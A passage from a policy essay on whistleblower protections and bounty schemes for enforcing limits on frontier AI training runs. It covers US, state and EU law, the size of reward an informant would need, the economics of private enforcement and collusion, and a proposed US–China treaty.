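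Even an anonymous informant can lose money on her shares. Suppose she owns $10 million worth of a company valued at $500 billion. A $1.2 billion fine is 0.24% of that value, so it would cost her about $24,000. But under the "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill, she could lose the whole $10 million. Colleagues with similar holdings could lose as much, and would have reason to resent whoever reported the breach. Harsher penalties for the company therefore give its staff more reason to keep quiet, unless the reward for reporting grows too.

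An employee who reports a breach may struggle to find similar work, because only a few companies train frontier models and their researchers tend to know one another. Anonymity also protects her less than it would at a large bank. If only ten people could read the logs for a forbidden run, managers would have a short list of suspects.

The law may not help much if a company fires an employee for reporting a breach. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees can see how long and public such a dispute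 becomes.

Confidentiality agreements can discourage reports even when a court wouldn't enforce them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that employees often don't know that such agreements are unenforceable. Bullock and Arnold add that the threat of a lawsuit can deter someone who would win it.

Finally, an engineer has to believe that someone will act on her report. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Debevoise, predicted that complaints about AI would rise as companies adopted it faster and the public grew more sceptical, even though the SEC and the Justice Department were enforcing less. She might reasonably conclude that her report would compete with more complaints for the attention of a less active regulator.

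### Which reports does the law protect?

According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the main protection for most frontier researchers is an ordinary California labour law that forbids employers from punishing staff for reporting a violation of any federal, state or local law. California's SB 53 adds protection for some AI safety staff, while New York, Illinois and the EU each set the scope of protection differently.

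| Law | Whom it protects | Must the conduct be unlawful? | Where the report can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, general labour law | Employees of any employer | Yes | A government agency or the employer |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents | No, but the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The attorney general, federal authorities or the employer |
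| New York, general labour law | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | No. A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety is enough | A public body or the employer |
| Illinois, general whistleblower law | Employees of any employer | No. It uses a similar test to New York's | A government agency or the employer |
| EU, 2019 whistleblower directive as applied to the AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants | Yes, it must be a breach of EU law | The employer or an authority, and the public in limited cases |
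| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | No. A substantial and specific danger is enough | The federal government or the employer |

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco finds that a run has passed a federal ceiling. California's general law protects her if she tells the government, whatever her job is. If the run is under the ceiling but the model seems dangerous, she is protected only if she belongs to the safety staff that SB 53 covers and the danger reaches that law's catastrophic threshold. A colleague in Chicago with the same evidence would need only a good-faith belief that the company's activity posed a substantial and specific danger.

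The Illinois law, as quoted by LawAI, plainly protects reports of lawful dangers as well as lawbreaking, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the only state that does so. New York nearly adopted a further rule for AI staff. The original RAISE bill set penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee a developer retaliated against, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Penalties of that size would not have deterred a company with $40 billion in turnover.

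Where she takes the evidence also matters. Job logs are probably trade secrets, and an employee who discloses them can face a lawsuit or even criminal charges. Since 2016 federal law has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. That would cover the engineer if she went to an authority, but it might not if she sold the logs to a private bounty hunter, as Quinn's scheme encourages her to do. California's labour law wouldn't protect her in that case. A legislature that wanted private hunters would have to extend both protections to the people who supply them with evidence.

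### The federal bill

In May 2025, U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect people who report violations of federal AI law, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. No contract could waive these rights, including an exit agreement like OpenAI's.

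Bullock and Arnold think it fills most of the gaps in current law. But it covers only reports made inside the company or to government officials, so it would not have protected people for signing the 2024 public letter. They see this limit as part of a balance with companies' legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets.

Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to go further than the bill on confidentiality agreements. The bill would let an employee defeat an unlawful agreement after the company tried to enforce it, but a company could still have her sign one and hope she believed it was binding. In finance, the SEC can punish a company for imposing such an agreement, and one company paid $18 million in fiscal 2024. Sayidali and colleagues would also add a sentence that explicitly defines taking back an employee's shares as retaliation. Without it, courts might treat private shares as too hard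 to value.

Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The House version went to committee in May 2025, and the committee has never held a session to amend and vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

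The amendment's chances don't look good. By 1 December, negotiations over technology in the defence bill centred on chip exports, and the four bills that Lau and colleagues list as sources of possible wording don't include it. If it fails, the sponsors will have to start again in January. Ted Lieu, who co-sponsors the House version, will then be better placed to help, because he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority.

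### Protection is not payment

In 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, issued an industry-wide alert urging workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. According to Mondaq, she cited laws on data security and computer hacking, her general civil powers, and the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January. None of these limits the size of a training run, so a tip about an enormous but properly disclosed run would give her little basis for a court case.

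James offers informants confidentiality but no money, and the six laws and bills in the table don't pay them either. An employee who wins a retaliation claim can get her job back or compensation for losing it, so at best she ends up roughly where she started, after a lawsuit. A reward can leave her better off, and it can also motivate someone who never suffers retaliation but would not otherwise have bothered to report.

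An employee of an AI company can already earn a reward for reporting a breach if it also involves fraud. Legal 500 gives the example of "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI, and the SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers for it. Similarly, a developer that falsely assured investors it was obeying a training ceiling might have committed securities fraud. If it made a false assurance to win a government contract, an employee might be able to sue under the False Claims Act. But a developer that trained a forbidden model and said nothing about it could avoid both risks.

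### A reward for reporting smuggled chips

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act comes closest to a bounty in American AI policy. It would pay people who report illegal exports of chips and other controlled goods. The terms appear in a release from the Office of Sen. Mike Rounds, *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*:

- An informant whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10–30% of what the government collects.
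- The Commerce Department's export-control bureau would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and update the informant every 30 days.
- Fines from export violations would finance the rewards, so Congress would not have to provide new money.
- The bureau would have to keep informants' identities confidential, and the law would protect them from retaliation.

The bill would bar known terrorists and criminals from claiming a reward, as well as federal employees who found the evidence while doing their jobs. Other outsiders apparently could claim one, so the bill is broader than the AI whistleblower bill, which covers only people who work for the company.

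The rewards could be large. Rounds' office refers to reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. If the government fined one of them $100 million and collected it all, the informant would receive $10 million to $30 million. But the fine may be hard to collect, since a shell company abroad can disappear with the money, and the informant receives a share only of what the government collects.

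Insiders could supply the evidence the bureau most needs, which is evidence of what a company knew. According to Lawfare, exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and the bureau is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties without evidence that a company knew what it was doing. Sales records may show where chips went, but an employee might have an email in which a manager admits knowing who the real buyer was.

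Outsiders can also detect breaches, though perhaps too late. The research firm TechInsights examined a Huawei chip and found that it appeared to come from TSMC's factories. TSMC then reported the violation to American authorities, but by then millions of chips had gone to China. A forbidden training run may not leave a physical object that outsiders can examine.

The 60-day rule only partly addresses the fear that nobody will act. The bureau would decide which reports were credible, and opening an investigation is much easier than finishing one. Commerce investigated Megaspeed before handing the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, but it did not blacklist the company until November 2026.

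The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The House had apparently not voted on it by early December, and it isn't among the chip bills that Lau and colleagues connect with the defence bill. IAPS, a research institute on AI policy, expects in its *Issue Brief* that the programme will pay for itself through new penalties. That seems plausible for smuggling, where transactions are large and frequent, but less so for a training ceiling, which might produce one case in five years.

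### How large would a reward have to be?

The engineer in the earlier examples would lose $3 million by reporting. A senior researcher could lose more. If reporting meant spending five years in a job that paid $1 million a year less, and she also forfeited $2 million in shares, about as much as Kokotajlo risked, she would lose about $6.3 million. This total values the lost pay at about $4.3 million, using a discount rate of 5% a year.

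She gets the reward only if the case succeeds. With a 50% chance of payment, the reward has to be at least $12.7 million for her to break even. A three-year wait for the money would raise that to about $14.7 million. The table leaves out the wait and adds a star researcher, who gives up $3 million a year for ten years and $10 million in shares. All the pay figures are assumptions, chosen to show how the break-even reward changes with pay.

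| Informant | Loss from reporting | Reward needed at a 50% chance of payment | Fine needed if she gets 30% | Fine needed if she gets 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $3 million | $6 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Senior researcher | $6.3 million | $12.7 million | $42 million | $127 million |
| Star researcher | $33 million | $66 million | $221 million | $663 million |

American fines are far too small to fund the bounties needed. New York and Illinois can impose up to $3 million for repeat violations. Even a 30% share of that would be only $900,000, or about 7% of what the senior researcher needs. California's maximum fine is $1 million. For a developer with $40 billion in turnover, 10% of the EU's maximum fine would be enough even for the star, but the EU doesn't pay informants.

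The calculation probably overstates what a scheme would have to pay, because the scheme needs only one informant. That could be someone who has already decided to leave, or a technician on an ordinary salary with access to the same logs, though a technician may not know what the logs mean. If the technician would lose $500,000 by reporting, a $1 million reward with even odds of being paid would be enough. Moral motives lower the price further, since someone who already wants to report may need only enough money to afford it.

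However, the calculation leaves out lost friendships, stress and years in court. A reward that only matches the lost earnings may not persuade someone who dreads these other harms.

### Will there be fewer people to notice?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warned in 2025 that automation could reduce the number of potential informants. Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest that this automation is under way, although they don't measure how many people could still report a breach. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. A September post by Anthropic on measuring the pace of AI development said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both of the post's figures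 come from ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The first figure does not mean that 80% fewer people could report a breach. Someone who used to write code may now review it, and she still knows what it is for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also says that people still set the company's research priorities. No developer has published figures on how many employees understand a given training run, so any claim about the effect on reporting is an inference.

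As automation shrank the staff, the chance of a leak would fall slowly at first and then steeply. In the earlier example, 100 people who each had an independent 3% chance of reporting gave a 95% chance of a leak. With a quarter of them gone, it would still be about 90%. With 20 people left, it would be 46%. If five trusted managers could run a project that once needed a department, it would be 14%.

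But the people who remain may be better witnesses. A manager who supervises dozens of AI agents may see the whole project, including the total number of operations, while a specialist on a large team saw only her own part. The manager would also be better paid, own more shares and be easier to identify, so she would need a larger reward to come forward.

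## How could bounties backfire, and can design prevent it?

A reward large enough to bring that manager forward would also tempt people to misuse it. Offenders might claim it themselves, and a witness might sell her silence to the developer for more than the state would pay for her evidence. Economists have debated such problems since the 1970s, mostly in relation to ordinary crimes, and some of their conclusions change when the offence is a forbidden training run.

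### Too much enforcement, or too little

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Becker and Stigler argued that private firms should take over much of the work of police and prosecutors. Whoever convicted an offender would keep the whole fine, and an enforcer who lost would pay the defendant's legal costs. One of their main reasons was to prevent bribery. A salaried official gains little from a conviction, so an offender who faces a large fine can easily offer him more to look away. An enforcer who keeps the full fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe.

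Landes and Posner replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (a 1974 working paper, published as an article in 1975) that a high fine would draw in too much enforcement. Suppose the fine is $10 million and hunters catch 20% of offenders, so an offender pays $2 million on average. If the legislature doubled the fine, a public authority could halve its detection rate to 10%, keep the average penalty at $2 million and save money, which is why Becker favoured high fines. Hunters who keep the fine would instead spend more on each case, because they could win twice as much. They might then catch 30% of offenders, which would raise the average penalty to $6 million. If competition kept their profits at zero, their spending would also rise from $2 million to $6 million per offence.

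In Landes and Posner's model, a private monopolist would spend less than competing hunters, but still too much. They thought this might explain why the American tax authority at the time paid informers at most 10% of the extra tax it collected. They claimed only that an ideal public agency would do better than private enforcers, not that real agencies do.

The argument that bounties would cause wasteful extra detection rests on Becker's trade-off between harm and enforcement costs. Most people who want a hard limit on AI reject that trade-off, so they see extra detection as a benefit. The waste would also be modest with only a handful of frontier developers, though it would grow if the limit were lowered enough to cover hundreds of organisations and bounty hunters searched them all.

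Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, showed that private enforcers may do too little when an offence is very harmful. Offenders' wealth limits the fine, so strong deterrence requires a high chance of detection, which is expensive. If deterrence works, few people offend and enforcers collect few fines. A government can run enforcement at a loss, but private firms have to break even. A later model, in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, strengthens the point because its enforcers foresee that strong deterrence will cut their income.

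This seems the more serious problem for AI. A firm of investigators that costs $10 million a year to run and wins a $10 million bounty once every five years loses $40 million over that time. It would need a $50 million bounty to break even. Polinsky proposes paying enforcers something other than the fine, which works in his model if they compete and cost less than public enforcement. But a bounty as large as the fine creates a different problem, because an offender can collect it. Paying hunters a retainer would be safer. Employees don't need one, since they learn about a breach through their ordinary jobs.

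### Offenders who collect their own bounty

In Landes and Posner's example, a thief takes property worth $10. He faces a 1% chance of conviction and a $1,000 fine, so each theft should cost him $10 on average. But suppose he always notices when an enforcer is about to catch him, turns himself in first and collects the fine as his own reward. He then only has to return the $10. Since this happens about once per hundred thefts, his average penalty is ten cents per theft.

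Quinn conceded in *Fine-Insured Bounties as AI Deterrent* that this would make it much easier to get away with an offence. The size of the reward determines how bad this is. With a $50 million fine:

| Reward | What the developer loses if an accomplice claims the reward and returns it | Bribes that would leave both the developer and an independent informant better off |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $40 million | Between $10 million and $50 million |
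| $25 million | $25 million | Between $25 million and $50 million |
| $50 million | Nothing | None |
| $60 million | It gains $10 million | None |

No size of reward prevents both bribery and collusion. If the reward is smaller than the fine, the developer can pay a witness more than the reward to stay silent and still lose less than the fine. If the reward is at least as large as the fine, an accomplice can claim it and pass it back to the developer, cancelling the whole penalty.

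A reward below the fine is still the better choice, because it limits how much self-reporting weakens deterrence. The developer with $500 million to gain faces a $1.2 billion fine. If an accomplice could always collect a 20% bounty just before an honest informant did, the developer's net loss would fall to $960 million, and the detection probability needed to deter it would rise from 42% to 52%. If the bounty were the whole fine, no detection probability would deter the developer.

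The law could also bar offenders from claiming bounties. Landes and Posner doubted that this would work by itself, because an offender can secretly hire someone else to make the report. The law could require the hired claimant to repay the reward and offer a second bounty for exposing the arrangement. The developer would then have to trust the claimant to keep quiet for years. That would help, but a fine larger than the reward protects the scheme even when nobody discovers the deal.

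A claim filed by a developer's friend might also shield a project from other claims. In the story about a drug dealer on Extinction Bounties, the dealer reports himself and becomes immune to anyone else who tries to implicate him. A developer could exploit such a rule by having a friend prove a small breach as soon as its run passed the ceiling, then finish the run without facing further claims. If an acquittal also blocked later claims, the friend could even present weak evidence and lose on purpose.

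Extinction Bounties proposes repeated fines, which deal with the first trick because each fine covers only the dates that the claimant named. If the friend proved a breach on the twelfth day of a 116-day run, other people could still claim for the remaining 104 days. To deal with a deliberate loss, the authority should see every claim when it arrives and have the right to take it over, and a private claimant's defeat should not stop the authority from bringing its own case. These rules would remove most of the shield's value, but only if the authority reads the claims it receives.

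### Selling silence

In Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*, a hunter finds a laboratory secretly training a dangerous model. The fine is $50 million and the bounty is $10 million, so the laboratory offers the hunter $15 million to keep quiet. He makes $5 million more than the bounty would have paid him, the laboratory saves $35 million, and the training continues.

Hanson discusses such deals on Overcoming Bias and thinks several obstacles would make them rare or cheap. The offender's insurer can't be sure that another hunter won't find the same evidence, or that the first won't sell it twice. The hunter may also have no evidence and be recording the conversation to get some. Because the hunter could always come back for more, the insurer would have to spread its payments over time. Hanson concludes that a hunter would on average get much less than the fine.

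Hanson thinks that isn't enough when the fine is much larger than the bounty, for example more than three times as large. He would then ban these deals, along with most contact between hunters and insurers. A hunter who learned of a planned offence could no longer sell the insurer a warning. Hanson accepts this drawback, reversing some of his earlier tolerance of blackmail, and expects insurers to notice most planned offences themselves. He might still let amateurs who find evidence by chance sell their silence, since they spend little on searching.

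The exception for amateurs would be a mistake under a hard limit, because the best witness to a forbidden run is an engineer who came across the evidence at work, and she is an amateur in Hanson's sense. Although Landes and Posner treat blackmail as a kind of private punishment because the offender pays, a $15 million payment is less than a third of the fine and doesn't stop the run. A ban on contact can't help when the witness works for the offender, who can disguise a bribe as a promotion or a grant of shares.

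Having more witnesses offers better protection. If ten people could each prove the breach, and each would gain $10 million and lose $3 million by reporting it, the developer would have to offer each of them at least $7 million to stay quiet. Buying their silence would cost $70 million, more than the fine. With three witnesses it would cost $21 million, and the developer would probably pay.

Financial regulators have operated with fines much larger than the rewards they pay informants. Extinction Bounties links a record $279 million SEC award to bribery at Ericsson, which had settled for about $1.06 billion. The difference of roughly $780 million left room for a secret deal to buy the informant's silence, yet the informant reported anyway. The case is encouraging, but informants who accept such deals don't become publicly known.

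A law could make paying for silence a separate offence, with a heavier penalty than the original breach, and let anyone who had taken a bribe report it without punishment. The developer would then have reason to fear everyone it had paid. This should work well against a project with dozens of witnesses, but would do little against one run by three loyal managers who own much of the company.

### Waiting for a larger fine

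How long a hunter would wait for a growing bounty depends on his rivals. Suppose the bounty is proportional to the number of days the run has spent above the ceiling, and let *h* be the chance each day that a rival reports first. A hunter who waits *t* days can expect a payment proportional to

*t* × (1 − *h*)ᵗ

which is highest when *t* is about 1/*h*. If the daily chance of losing to a rival is 5%, he does best by waiting about 20 days. At 1%, he waits about 100 days, by which time the run is nearly over. Secrecy therefore makes the delay worse, since a hunter who is confident that nobody else knows can afford to be patient.

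Landes and Posner describe the same temptation with attempted crimes, which usually carry a lower penalty than completed ones.

The law can remedy this fairly simply by setting the bounty in advance, paying the full amount for proof that a developer is preparing a forbidden run, and reducing it for people who delay reporting their evidence. The developer could still owe a daily fine. An honest engineer may need several weeks to check the logs and find a lawyer, so the reductions should start late and stay small at first. This design rules out Hanson's idea of a bounty that rises until somebody claims it, at least for offences still in progress.

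### False accusations

Wrongful penalties punish innocent developers and also weaken the incentive to obey. Let *p* be the chance that a tribunal penalises a developer that breaks the limit, and *q* the chance that it wrongly penalises one that complies. A developer that breaks the limit ends up with *g* − *pf* on average, while one that complies ends up with −*qf*. Compliance is the better choice only if

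(*p* − *q*) × *f* > *g*

With the $1.2 billion fine and a 50% chance of conviction, the expected penalty is $600 million, enough to deter a developer that would gain $500 million by breaking the limit. If a compliant developer also faces a 10% chance of conviction, breaking the limit adds only $480 million to the expected penalty, which is less than the gain, so the fine no longer deters the developer.

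Beri and Baker conclude that the number of false reports matters less for compliance than how often they succeed. The number still matters because, as *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program* points out, the SEC has to spend time on a frivolous tip while the sender loses nothing by submitting it.

Landes and Posner are not very worried about deliberate lies, because proving something true usually costs less than proving something false, so framing an innocent company would normally be a poor investment. They add that public officials also suppress evidence and entrap people. But Hanson's *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers* lists false accusations and perjury among the complaints about bounty hunters in England. With AI, honest mistakes may be more common than deliberate lies, since a technician who sees ten thousand chips busy for four months could easily mistake eleven legal runs for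 one illegal run.

A demanding standard of proof helps with both. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are true. A lenient tribunal that convicts in 90% of the true cases and 15% of the false ones makes 18 correct convictions and 12 wrong ones. A strict tribunal that convicts in 70% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones makes 14 correct convictions and about one wrong one. The strict tribunal misses four more offenders, but it cuts the share of convictions that are wrong from 40% to about 5%. *A Public Choice Theory of Criminal Procedure* (Hylton and Khanna, 2001) describes the harm of false convictions as the usual justification for rules that favour defendants, although it proposes a different one.

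The authority doesn't need the same standard of proof at every stage. It could demand the job logs on reasonable suspicion, but impose a large fine only after strict proof from the logs and the saved weights. An innocent developer could then clear itself, though it would have to show inspectors some confidential records.

Deposits discourage weak claims without much affecting strong ones. A claim with a 1% chance of winning $10 million is worth an average of $100,000 to the person who files it. If she had to deposit $200,000 and lost it whenever the claim failed, she would lose about $98,000 on average and wouldn't file. Someone with a 90% chance of winning would forfeit an average of only $20,000, against an expected bounty of $9 million.

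Becker and Stigler's rule that a losing claimant pays the defendant's costs is too harsh for an employee. If the developer spent $20 million on lawyers, even a 10% chance of owing that sum would deter an engineer with an excellent case. A workable scheme would probably require a deposit for a private lawsuit but not for a confidential tip to the authority. A bounty hunter or law firm could advance the deposit. The scheme would reserve heavier penalties for people who knowingly lied.

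Paying the first claimant also encourages people to file accusations without evidence. Landes and Posner predicted that people would file them against large corporations, then wait for competent investigators to buy their place in the queue. The tribunal can prevent this by giving a claim a place in the queue only if it includes records or a detailed first-hand account.

### Harm to lawful work

Quinn concedes in *The Catches* that large fines and poorly defined offences could scare researchers away from useful work, including work on AI safety. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people to test ways of detecting the deception. A ban on research into deceptive AI might cover that experiment, and a bounty hunter who stood to gain $10 million would have a strong incentive to argue that it did. A limit on computing power causes much less trouble if the experiment uses a small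 model.

Even a clear ceiling will sometimes forbid harmless conduct. Landes and Posner argue that nearly all rules forbid more than they were meant to, and that officials soften them by ignoring harmless breaches, as police do with minor traffic offences. Private bounty hunters have no reason to ignore such breaches. If a developer counted its operations in good faith and finished 1% over the limit, an authority might send a warning, but a hunter would sue for the full $50 million.

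The authority could therefore let laboratories describe experiments in advance and publish rulings on whether they were legal. Small accidental excesses could carry small fines. The authority could also be allowed to block private claims, but this would bring back the official discretion that Hanson wanted to escape. Requiring it to act by a deadline and give written reasons that a judge could review would limit that danger. These protections should work tolerably well for a computing ceiling. But a ban on kinds of research would require the authority to judge projects one by one, and many researchers would find it easier to work on something else.

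Trust between colleagues is harder to protect. Quinn recommends bounties as a way of "turning your closest colleagues into your most terrifying enemies". That is a fair aim against a drug gang, but most people in an AI company would be doing lawful work. If they feared one another, they might write less down and share fewer results, including results about safety problems. Managers would also have an excuse to tell each employee as little as possible. In the earlier example, cutting the number of people who knew about a breach from 100 to 10 lowered the chance of a leak from 95% to 26%, so a bounty scheme that encouraged secrecy could make breaches harder to detect.

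Limiting bounties to a few serious breaches and creating a legal duty to keep job logs would both reduce the suspicion. The law could also hold an employee's place in the bounty queue for, say, 30 days while she raises a concern internally. That would give her employer time to correct a misunderstanding, but a guilty employer could use it to destroy evidence, so she should be able to file a sealed copy of the evidence with the authority first.

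Beri and Baker warn that developers could cite a very generous reward programme as a reason not to accept audits. They suggest introducing rewards gradually in some circumstances, and perhaps excluding or limiting people such as auditors, who already have a strong incentive to find wrongdoing.

Leaks of confidential material could do more damage than suspicion. A model's saved weights are among the best evidence of a forbidden training run, and under a private scheme a bounty hunter would want a copy. That copy might be worth far more than the bounty to a rival company or a foreign government, so a scheme meant to prevent a dangerous model could end up spreading it.

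The informant can supply job logs or tell the authority where the evidence is, and the authority can inspect the weights on the developer's premises, so she doesn't need to take them. The law should refuse a bounty to anyone who copies the weights and require part of the hearing to be private. This remedy is convincing if an authority receives the evidence, but much less so if private hunters buy and sell it. That is a good reason to prefer the milder design, in which an informant receives a share of a public penalty.

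Payment may also displace moral motives. A person who would have reported out of conscience might hesitate if colleagues were likely to think she had done it for money, as the developer's lawyers would certainly suggest. If ten people each have a 3% chance of reporting, a reward that raised that figure to 4% would increase the chance of a leak from 26% to 34%. If the reward deterred more people than it attracted and the figure fell to 2%, the chance of a leak would drop to 18%. Experiments on displacement have produced conflicting results, but Beri and Baker judge that the benefits of rewards outweigh the costs, and evidence from the False Claims Act supports their view. Letting informants decline the money or give it to charity would cost nothing and might keep some of those who dislike being paid.

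### Evidence that a public scheme should refuse

Early advocacy of AI bounties mentioned unlawful methods. *Fine-Insured Bounties as AI Deterrent* notes that someone whose virus recorded the activity of many people's chips would have valuable information to sell to insurers and bounty hunters. It also suggests that high bounties could lead people to bring outsiders into a state with a bounty law to "extort the bounty from them". Quinn framed part of the essay as a joke, and a disclaimer on his later site says the site's examples are not invitations to private policing or unlawful conduct.

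A public scheme would have to exclude both methods explicitly, because a large enough bounty would motivate people to use them even if nobody recommended them. Malicious software on a developer's chips would expose the developer's model weights to thieves and harm innocent customers. It would also undermine the evidence, since an intruder who can read a job log can often change it, and the developer could plausibly blame the intruder for any incriminating entry. Threats and kidnapping are serious crimes, and frightened people confess to things they haven't done. Each false confession that a tribunal accepted would raise *q* and weaken the deterrent.

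The scheme doesn't require hunters to use force. In Hanson's version, the insurer is liable if its client fails to appear in court or escapes punishment, so only the insurer needs to detain anyone. In a scheme run by a public authority, the police can do it.

The rule against unlawful evidence needs careful wording, because developers would call almost any disclosure theft. An engineer who copies job logs that her work entitles her to read and gives them to the authority should remain eligible. Someone who breaks into a server and takes files should be ineligible, as should a bounty hunter who buys those files. Claimants would have to state under oath how they obtained their evidence and whom they paid for it.

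A harder case is a burglar who sends the authority genuine proof of a forbidden run. Ignoring the proof would let a dangerous project continue, while paying for it would encourage more burglaries. The authority could use the proof as grounds to demand the developer's own records, if the courts allowed it, and pay the burglar nothing.

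## Can enforcement reach across borders?

An authority can demand a developer's records only where it can enforce its orders. If a company trains a forbidden model abroad, or a foreign government trains one, the authority may have an informant's evidence but no legal way to check it.

Moving a training run abroad could be fairly cheap. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 29,000 chips takes about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. At home, a 50% chance of a $1.2 billion fine would deter a developer with $500 million to gain. If the developer could rent the chips in a country without a limit, it would come out about $360 million ahead, even if the whole rent were an extra cost.

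The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres shows that American chip controls have already run into this problem. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States.

A legislature can close part of the gap by applying its limit to its own companies wherever they train models, but this works less well for foreign developers.

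| Developer | What an American authority could reach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| American company training abroad | Its money, managers and customers at home | The chips and records are under another country's law |
| Foreign company with American business | Its American assets and sales | Its government may refuse to hand over evidence or people |
| Foreign company without American business | Perhaps its supply of American chips | Its government may pay the fine or supply other chips |
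| Foreign state project | Very little | The state controls the police, the courts and the evidence |

A fine deters a foreign company only up to the amount an authority can collect, as with a researcher who can't pay. If the company has only $100 million within the authority's reach, even certain detection won't deter it from a $500 million gain. If its government repays the fine, the company loses nothing. When a state fines its own laboratory, the money just moves between government departments.

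A bounty funded by fines has the same weakness. Other governments could still use the informant's evidence to impose sanctions or start their own investigations, but the money for her reward would have to come from something other than fines.

A country that stops alone may also lose its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

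### The proposed agreement

Scher and his colleagues therefore propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries would join. The two would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the system from day to day.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The country submits the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
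| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start at a tenth of the level in the Sanders–Casar bill. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would have been illegal under this ban.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer using unmonitored chips could hardly break the ban without combining several groups. Countries would have 120 days to register their larger groups and would update the register at least every 90 days.

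Like Barnett's plan, the agreement would restrict research as well as training. It would also cover work on better AI chips. The United States and China would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers now work, and place auditors in selected organisations. A researcher's own government could supervise her interview to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but few people would reveal a secret state project in front of one of their government's officials.

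A country that suspected a breach would first ask for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site). The host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 inspections of this kind a year. If the council found a breach, it could require closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage or bomb the data centre, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

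The inspection rule has a serious weakness. The council must agree unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the procedure, is stricter, since an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Under the proposed rule, if one superpower suspected the other of a violation, it would have to rely on its own intelligence services and could end up choosing between sanctions and an attack on a nuclear power.

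According to the paper, the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but the paper acknowledges that the political will does not exist. It also names secret state-backed projects inside member countries as one way the agreement could fail.

### What it offers informants

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a full treaty text with fairly generous terms for whistleblowers. The terms cover employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report an actual or planned breach in good faith, as well as relatives and close associates whom the report puts at risk.

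- Governments could not dismiss, prosecute, imprison or otherwise punish them, and confidentiality agreements could not prevent a report.
- The technical body and each member country would run confidential reporting channels, with an option to stay anonymous.
- Member countries would offer asylum or similar protection to informants and their families, provide travel documents and arrange safe passage.

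The text promises "incentives" but does not set a reward. The accompanying notes say that states could pay informants but warn that this "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

Another clause could undermine the promise of confidentiality by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Suppose an engineer in Shanghai reports a forbidden run at a Chinese military laboratory. The body should withhold her name unless disclosure is strictly necessary, but her report would still go to Beijing, and its details could identify her. An engineer at a secret American project would face the same risk, because her report would go to Washington.

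### Citizens as arms inspectors

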